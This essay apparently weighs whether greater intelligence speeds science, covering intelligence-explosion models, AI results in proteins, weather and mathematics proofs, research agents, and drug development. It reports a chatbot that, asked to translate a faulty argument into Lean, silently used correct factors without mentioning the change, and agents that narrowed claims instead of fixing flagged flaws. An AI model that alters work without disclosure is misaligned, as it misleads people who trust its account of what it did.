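Jones studies what happens when AI takes over a given share of tasks, but he does not explain what determines that share. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% advance in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). If μ were 0.5, a tenfold advance would shrink a human-only share of 60% to about 19%. More intelligence could then bring both better machines and more automation, whereas Jones's figure of 2.25 allows only for better machines. This model covers only AI research, and it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow the work.

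The list of tasks can also get longer. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the work. Jones adds that new tools may create new tasks for people. For instance, AI systems make mistakes, so somebody has to check their results. Until machines can do this checking reliably, it may cancel part of the gain from automation.

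A larger omission is that Jones holds people's productivity fixed at the tasks they retain. Better thinking could raise it by improving their choice of experiments. Suppose that machines became infinitely capable at the tasks they do now and also advised people so well that every remaining task needed half as many attempts. The ceiling would rise from 2.25 to 4.5. Reaching ten would require cutting attempts to less than a quarter of today's number. Whether that is possible depends on how many of today's experiments a well-informed person could have known were unnecessary, and none of these models estimates that number. The gain is also limited because people would still have to run the experiments whose results even a perfect adviser couldn't predict.

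Robots could relax the physical limits by taking over laboratory work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will set off an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. The paper says there might be fixed delays of a few years between an increase in research effort and the resulting progress, but argues that these would only postpone a century's worth of progress in a decade, not prevent it.

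Kording and Marinescu are less hopeful about robots because their price has fallen slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fivefold drop, and the decline is slowing. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall about 33,000-fold over the same period. Past prices are an imperfect guide, since better AI might improve the design of robots or let cheap ones do more. But even if robots were free, a study of aging in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

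### Could AI research escape the limit?

AI research could speed up more than most fields because most of its experiments run on computers. Better software alone might even cause an intelligence explosion, though the AI systems would still need chips to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data among the possible bottlenecks.

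Tom Davidson, who thinks such a software explosion is possible, examines the objection about chips in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He starts with a formula of the same kind as Kording and Marinescu's, which gives equal weight to two inputs, thinking and computing power. If the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of thinking becomes infinite, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(−1/θ). This limit is 32 when θ is −0.2, which he rounds to 30, and 2 when θ is −1. It is about 6 when θ is −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. Economists' estimates of θ run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

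Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but forecasting the effects of superintelligence requires extrapolating them over many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods give values closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff will be crowded at first, but its managers can rearrange the work.

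Davidson also argues that researchers need chips only to run experiments, and that if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of the same ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest AI systems count. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. Researchers might also find a way to make progress with few large experiments, and they would need only one.

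Another of his reasons is weaker. He finds a maximum speed-up below ten implausible, and below thirty somewhat implausible, so he concludes that θ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases these judgments partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. But the maximum speed-up is what he wants to estimate, so anyone who doubts the researchers' guesses has no reason to accept the resulting range for θ.

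One reader gave Davidson a better argument from history. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while human labour has grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If neither could substitute for the other, one of them should be almost worthless by now, but companies still spend heavily on both. Davidson accepted this as evidence against the simple formula with a strongly negative θ. He thought it was weaker evidence against a version that counts large experiments instead of chips, because the number of large experiments has grown much less.

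*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a separate study with an almost identical title, uses data from AI companies to estimate how well thinking can replace computing power. Thinking is a ready replacement in the study's basic model, but it can barely replace computing power in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The result therefore depends on whether progress needs the largest experiments, which nobody has yet established.

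Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, bring gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much computing power for training, despite any shortage of chips. He calls the numbers very tentative and thinks shortages would probably matter more in the later stages than at the start.

Such an explosion would produce better AI researchers, but not necessarily better chemists. Another reader objected that nobody learns chemistry "just by playing around with GPUs", the chips that run AI. Davidson answered that AI systems would learn efficiently from few examples and share what they learned, so each copy could draw on a thousand experiments where a human expert might know ten. Sharing results would not remove the need to run the experiments.

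### Ideas that get harder to find

The speed-ups in Jones's examples are all immediate. Later effects depend on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones (a different economist) and colleagues (2020) present evidence that it gets harder. They write long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and find in many industries and firms that the number is rising while productivity falls. The standard example is the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. In the early 1970s, chip companies achieved each doubling with less than an eighteenth of the researchers they need today. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year.

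At that rate it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. Suppose AI instead multiplied the effort by ten once, and the effort then stayed constant. Progress would at first be ten times as fast, but the easier ideas would also run out ten times as fast. If the difficulty depends only on how far the technology has already come, progress would return to its old pace after about 13 years, by which time the industry would have made about 33 years' worth of advances. That gain is valuable, but it is much smaller than the 130 years' worth that the initial speed would have produced if it had lasted. To avoid the slowdown, AI would have to keep adding research effort, which it could do only while it stayed below ceilings like those in Jones's model.

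The decline depends partly on what counts as a constant amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects to treating steady percentage growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, each would add nearly two million times as much density as each researcher did in the first doubling.

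For chips, percentages are probably the better measure, since many uses of computing depend on repeated doublings. Health is different, because people care about extra years of life, not the percentage by which lifespans grow. Yet Kording and Marinescu note that Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in medicine, going back at least to the 1980s. Researchers used computers far more over those decades, but that was not enough to reverse the decline.

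## What have narrow and general AI systems solved so far?

### Proteins, crystals and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The program first looks up similar chains from other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network turns many such clues into coordinates for the atoms, with a confidence score for each part.

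DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had been building since 1971. Biologists also supplied the test, a contest called CASP that is held every two years. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, give the competing teams only the amino acid sequences, and compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8, as John Jumper and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

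AlphaFold left many questions about proteins unanswered. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and many proteins have no single fixed shape. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts with very high confidence scores. Biologists who must be sure of a detail still need experiments, and knowing a protein's shape is not enough to determine whether blocking it would help a patient.

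DeepMind applied a similar approach to crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Amil Merchant and colleagues, describes GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. About 380,000 of them looked stable, meaning they would not break down into lower-energy compounds. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, a standard physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the network was then trained further on the results. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

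Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined GNoME's proposals in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. One problem is that the calculation assigns every atom a fixed place. In real crystals, atoms of similar metals often swap places at random, so several "new" ordered crystals may be versions of one known disordered material. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) found this problem in the work of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that had reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. They concluded that it had made no new materials and that about two thirds of the 41 were probably known disordered compounds. GNoME's check calculated energy quickly and cheaply, but chemists wanted materials that people could make and use.

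Weather forecasting had a better check, because the weather soon shows whether a forecast was right. DeepMind trained its GraphCast system on 39 years of global weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) found that it beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute. GraphCast still relied on physics-based modelling, because the European weather centre had used a physical model to fill gaps in the observations behind its training data. Such systems can also fail on events unlike any in their records. When Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from a similar model's training data, the model could not forecast the strongest ones.

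All three systems learned from records that people had spent decades building, and each produced one kind of output that a computer could score with little computation. People also decided what to score, and they chose well for proteins and weather but less well for crystals.

### A million-dollar problem in 88 hours

General systems had a poor start in research mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. This was useful, but other mathematicians had already solved the problems.

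Within a year, general systems were producing new proofs. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had started an unreleased model on all six open Millennium problems a week earlier, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. As many as 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing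 (so far)* (2026), the computing cost $6–10 million.

Human mathematicians were already close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using the mathematicians' prompts or proofs.

Few mathematicians doubt the result, because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language that rejects any step of a proof that doesn't follow from earlier ones. The code compiled, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that it does not match the 166-page paper it accompanies. For example, one estimate in the paper needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code needs five, which makes it weaker.

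They give a school-level example of how this can happen. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Somebody might "prove" this by factorising the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they gave a chatbot this faulty argument and asked it to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem but could not show that the written argument was wrong.

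Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Navier-Stokes code does contain a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper, which people still have to check.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent group of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

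One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

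A correct result may still be unimportant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found only seven relevant. Several mathematicians also suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, it did a part of research that people usually do, although it is easier to choose a question one can answer than to answer one that others have chosen.

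Later in October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that the equations behind much of particle physics make mathematical sense. Five outside physicists spent two weeks checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem and were satisfied that it did, but they did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He thinks the other half of the problem, for which nobody has laid such groundwork, is probably far from solved.

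### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood; Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admitted he could not yet explain.

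The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later and described how volunteers had checked it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then rechecked the whole proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

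Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems, but it is incomplete. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

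On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result, in which no outside force drives the fluid. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, so nobody outside the team could confirm it.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI can make progress where experts have failed, but weaker evidence that the problems needed more intelligence than any person has. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Masullo had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. The 940-page draft is far from ready by Masullo's own account (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and sees no major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann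 Hypothesis been solved?*. If Conrad is right, people would have solved the problem without AI, but later.

These problems are also not fully open-ended. Although no one knew how to solve them, mathematicians had agreed long before on exactly what a solution must prove.

### Laboratory science

Results from biology are harder to credit to a machine, because people supply the experiments. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, which runs several agents on the company's general model, Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses, while others criticise and rank them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. His group had found the answer through years of experiments but had not yet published it. The pieces borrow tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria.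 Within two days the system ranked this explanation first.

That is impressive, but the group had posed the question, done the laboratory work and checked the answer against its own results. New Scientist later reported that a 2023 paper by the group, which the system had used, already contained an important part of the idea. Connecting published clues is still valuable, and Amodei hopes this skill will lead to hundreds of discoveries. But the system chose among possible explanations, and only the experiments could show which was true.

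A dispute in September 2026 was also about how to divide credit between people and AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said in The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. By the group's account, people chose the problem and supplied much of the evidence. A fair test of Claude's contribution would be to give the same question to a copy of Claude that had never seen the group's findings.

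### Good engineers, poor researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They found two teams of AI researchers whose papers were written but not yet public, so no system could look up the findings. The teams wrote out their central research questions without hinting at promising methods. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power for experiments to write a paper answering each question. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

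The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the paper's grader called a "huge leap".

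The two agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original teams' first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see how much remained. An AI reviewer built into the set-up rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

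Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan already regarded AI as a normal technology, but they published the reviews and logs so that others could judge the results. A run with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. More capable models have come out since, so agents may now be able to do more than the study found.

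### Generality, scale or an automatic checker?

The table shows how much of each result depended on people or on other software.

| Result | Who posed the question | Who gathered the evidence | Who checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | Experimental laboratories | CASP's organisers, against unpublished structures |
| GNoME | DeepMind | Earlier researchers, then DeepMind's own calculations | A physics calculation; laboratories, for 736 crystals |
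| GraphCast | Weather forecasters | Weather services | DeepMind, against recorded weather |
| Navier-Stokes proof | Mathematicians | No laboratory work | Lean, for the theorem but not the paper |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI and perhaps its model | No laboratory work | Lean, for about 42% of the main results |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | No laboratory work | Lean and several independent programs |
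| AI co-scientist's explanation | Penadés's group | The same group | The same group |
| Agents' two papers | The original teams | The agents, on computers | Members of the original teams |

Scale clearly mattered for Navier-Stokes. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about a century of continuous work. But the average result in the October release took only as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which was already on sale. A large number of agents can't explain those results, although OpenAI could choose the best from thousands of attempts.

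An automatic checker doesn't fully explain these results either. OpenAI's agents finished their Navier-Stokes proof before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, so Lean apparently confirmed the proof but did not guide the search. More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof. Checkers probably matter more during training, when developers reward a model for answers that a program can confirm. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people "can definitely test".

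In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. General models have since produced the major proofs of 2026.

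Breadth is a plausible reason for this, since a model trained on every branch of mathematics can apply a method from one branch to a problem in a distant one. But these models have also had a great deal of mathematical training. OpenAI describes the one behind the Navier-Stokes proof as significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model at the time. It is therefore unclear how much of the success came from general ability and how much from mathematical training. The proofs also relied on Lean, a very narrow tool.

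General models have no similar advantage with proteins or weather. Most of mathematics is written down, so a language model can learn it from text, but weather forecasts depend on millions of measurements of temperature, wind and pressure. A system built to process those measurements can learn more from them than one trained mainly on text.

### Does feedback explain the record?

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that intelligence needs input and becomes more powerful as that input gets faster and clearer. He uses this to explain why AI succeeds in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, which all have plenty of data, quick feedback and definite right answers. Curing cancer doesn't meet these conditions, because experiments on living systems can take years. He expects the power of intelligence to stop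 growing, since people use it first where feedback is best and the remaining problems are those where it is less useful.

AI has mostly succeeded where results are easy to check. It has done best at proofs and forecasts, and agents did well at engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, but badly at judging whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Part of this pattern may come from how soon successes are recognized. A proof that passes Lean can make headlines within a day, while a good hypothesis in biology may wait years for confirmation. AI could therefore be contributing more in slow fields than the record shows.

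AlphaFold is a less clear example because experiments to determine protein structures were slow. But once biologists had stored enough structures in one archive, a network could learn from all of them in weeks. Slow experiments can therefore support fast learning if researchers collect the results in a consistent form.

GNoME and the research agents both had fast feedback and still went wrong. GNoME's physics calculation gave clear results, but it measured only part of what chemists cared about. The agents' AI reviewer was fast and often right, but it listed fatal flaws beside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Besides being fast, feedback has to measure the right thing, and whoever receives it needs enough judgement to act on it.

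Mukunda's historical examples are less convincing than his main point. He notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to plants that made uranium and plutonium. This shows that brilliant physicists were not enough to build the bomb, but they may still have been necessary, as Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945.

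He also contrasts Samuel Langley, whose well-funded aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River in 1903, with the Wright brothers, who made constant corrections and tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. But the Wrights decided to use a wind tunnel because it would give them quick answers, and that decision took intelligence. A more capable researcher might likewise find faster ways to test ideas in other fields, so today's slow feedback does not set a permanent limit on what intelligence can achieve.

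Mukunda's column appeared two months before the Riemann proof, which surprised almost everyone. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is consistent with Mukunda's view, because he expects AI to do best in mathematics. Evidence against his view would be an undisputed discovery by a general system in a field where each test takes years. The closest examples are the co-scientist's explanation and the enzyme system, but in both cases people had spent years on the problem before the AI system contributed.

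## Is intelligence what holds back cures for diseases such as cancer?

Mathematicians can check some proofs within a day, but a drug company has to test its ideas for years, mostly in people, before it knows whether they were right. More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. The time that greater intelligence would save in developing cures depends on which steps delay drugs, and why.

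### From target to patient

Drug research usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that scientists think drives a disease. Choosing a good target takes thought, but also knowledge that nobody has yet. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, estimates that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. He gave this figure to the Financial Times in November 2026, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*.

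Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target. This step is mostly thinking and calculation, and AI has already changed it. Novartis researchers used AI to design 15 million possible compounds against Huntington's disease and made about 60 of them, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). Researchers test the best compounds in cells and animals, where the main limit is how closely a mouse resembles a patient. The work before human trials takes four years on average, and Narasimhan says AI can shorten it by up to two years.

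Drugs go through three phases of human trials, and then regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the results. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, worked out how many drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | What it tests | Share of drugs that pass | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Whether people tolerate the drug | 52% | How well animals predict safety in people |
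| Phase 2 | Whether it seems to help patients | 29% | How well scientists understand the disease |
| Phase 3 | Whether it beats a placebo or the usual treatment in a large group | 58% | Number of patients and length of follow-up |
| Review | Whether the evidence is good enough | 91% | Regulators' standards and staff |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, which agrees with Narasimhan's figure of 8%. For cancer drugs, the association found only 5.3%. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because researchers usually learn there whether the target matters in patients.

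Narasimhan says the whole process takes 12 years, which leaves about eight for trials and review. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, similarly says in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug.

### Faster design or better candidates?

Suppose every drug spends four years in design and animal tests and eight in trials and review, and 8% of the drugs entering trials succeed. Now suppose AI eliminates the first four years, which is generous because animal tests would still take time. A successful drug would reach patients after eight years instead of 12, and, as Amdahl's law implies, no further improvement in design could shorten the wait.

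If AI instead doubled the success rate and left both periods unchanged, 16 out of 100 drugs entering trials would win approval rather than eight, but each would still take 12 years.

| | Today | Instant design | Doubled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before human trials | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Years of trials and review | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total wait for a given drug | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | 8 | 8 | 16 |

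Teslo draws the same distinction in Transformer, where she notes that better odds of success do not speed up the process of proving that a drug works. That is true of any single drug, but a patient is usually waiting for any drug that works. If one new drug for the patient's disease enters trials each year and 8% succeed, the first successful drug enters trials an average of 11.5 years after the first candidate does. It reaches the patient eight years later, for a total of 19.5 years. At a success rate of 16%, the average total is about 13 years. Better candidates would save the patient more than six years without shortening any trial, which is more than instant design would save.

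Sending more candidates into trials could also lead to the first success sooner, but testing each one takes money and patients. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky warns that AI is flooding the system with new molecules while nobody can increase the number of patients available for trials.

Narasimhan expects that within ten years AI will cut the average drug development time from 12 years to eight and raise the success rate from 8% to 12%. He thinks drugs will still need tests in animals and then in people, so some of the four years saved would have to come from shorter trials. He says trials can get much shorter only if regulators are convinced that researchers can predict how a drug will behave in the body.

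### Why better predictions beat more compounds

In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley treat every laboratory test as a forecast of what a drug will do in patients. They measure the forecast's quality, which they call predictive validity, by the correlation between the test's results and the results in people. A correlation of zero means the test is no better than chance, and a correlation of one means it is perfect. They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

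A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose researchers test 1,000 compounds and develop the one with the best score. If the correlation between test scores and benefit in patients is 0.4, the chosen compound will on average work 1.3 standard deviations better in patients than a typical one, which puts it roughly in the top tenth. Testing 10,000 compounds raises this only to 1.54, while testing the original 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.62. The best score grows slowly as the number of compounds rises, and much of the growth comes from compounds that do well on the test but are no better than usual for patients.

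Tests in mice often mislead cancer researchers. Javorsky says 97% of cures that work in mice fail in people. A tumour implanted in a young mouse a few weeks ago differs in many ways from one that has been evolving in an old woman for a decade.

Scannell had earlier named the long decline in drug research productivity "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law backwards. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years, although scientists' tools improved enormously. Teslo takes this as evidence that more scientific capability does not bring more medicines by itself. But the decline has other causes, including stricter rules and competition from good older drugs, so it does not show that the better tools were useless. Teslo adds that the decline has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has improved predictive validity, as Scannell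 and Bosley would expect. Another reason she gives is that companies have moved towards cancer and rare diseases, for which regulators often ask for less evidence.

An AI system that designs millions more compounds is therefore much less valuable than one that predicts which of them will help people. Many researchers hope to get such predictions from virtual cells, computer models of how a cell responds to a drug or a change in its genes. With a good virtual cell, a laboratory could simulate far more experiments than it could carry out. But a model trained only on cells in dishes learns to predict what happens in a dish, so even a perfect version would be no better a guide to patients than the dish experiments themselves.

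### Many diseases and few measurements

In *AI vs Cancer* (Future of Life Institute, March 2026), the physician-scientist Javorsky makes the most detailed case that intelligence is not the main obstacle to curing cancer. She begins with the variety of the disease. In 2000 two biologists listed six "hallmarks", or abilities that cells acquire as they become cancerous, and by 2022 the list had grown to 14. Cells within one tumour can also differ from each other, so a drug may kill most of them and leave the rest to grow back. A more intelligent researcher might find a combination of drugs that kills them all, but only after somebody had measured which cells the tumour contained.

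Few such measurements exist. Javorsky points out that hospitals designed their electronic records for billing and that the United States has no national collection linking patients' genes, scans and outcomes. She also cites estimates that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. An AI system that learns from the published literature will learn the false findings along with the true ones.

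A superintelligence could not work out biology from physics by simulating every atom in a person, because according to Javorsky, simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in chips. A coarser model of the body might be enough, since weather forecasters make good forecasts without simulating every molecule of air. But forecasters have equations for the atmosphere, and nobody has similar equations for a human being, so the coarser model would have to come from measurements too.

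More intelligent systems could help collect health data. AI systems have already found early signs of Alzheimer's disease using data from UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. Robots might also do more of the laboratory work. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody can yet build anything like the human hand, and biologists need good hands to hold a wriggling mouse pup or place an electrode.

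Some drugs fail because too few people would buy them. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and described in 2020 but that is still unavailable. Doctors save new antibiotics for infections that resist the old ones, so sales are too small to pay for trials. By her account, a fairly simple AI system has already supplied the intelligence needed, but that has not been enough to get the drug to patients.

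Her historical argument is weaker. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, while deaths from cancer stayed largely flat. But more papers don't necessarily mean more intelligence, especially if many of them are wrong, and death rates have fallen. The American Cancer Society calculates that the US death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. Much of that fall came from less smoking and earlier detection, which supports her wider point that better drugs are not the only way to save lives. Progress has also been very uneven. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father developed it in 2011, and is now 21.9%.

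Javorsky is optimistic about today's AI, which can find breast cancer in mammograms, flag compounds that resemble known poisons, design molecules and help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Small companies and universities built most of these tools for one task each, using good data. She would rather spend money on them than on superintelligence, and contrasts the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on superintelligence in 2026. But those investors expect profits from every kind of work, and if they stopped funding AI, most of their money would probably not go to cancer research.

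The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of her essay. In *F Cancer*, he adds that medicine also needs AI that reasons better about biology. The two views are compatible if data and reasoning are both in short supply, since new measurements are more useful to someone who can interpret them.

### Rules and money

Teslo thinks trials and regulation will hold medicine back even more once AI speeds up the earlier steps. In 2025 doctors saved a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing treatment they made just for him. Teslo reports that the scientists know how to treat the next child but cannot easily do so, because regulators' requirements help make manufacturing too expensive. The biotechnology company Adaptimmune brought two new treatments for rare cancers to market but is struggling to survive the cost of developing them.

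Teslo's evidence that faster trials help comes partly from China. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that large Western drug companies make, up from none ten years ago. She credits faster trials for much of this growth. But China also trained many more scientists and invested heavily in the industry over the same period, so we can't tell from this evidence how much the faster trials contributed.

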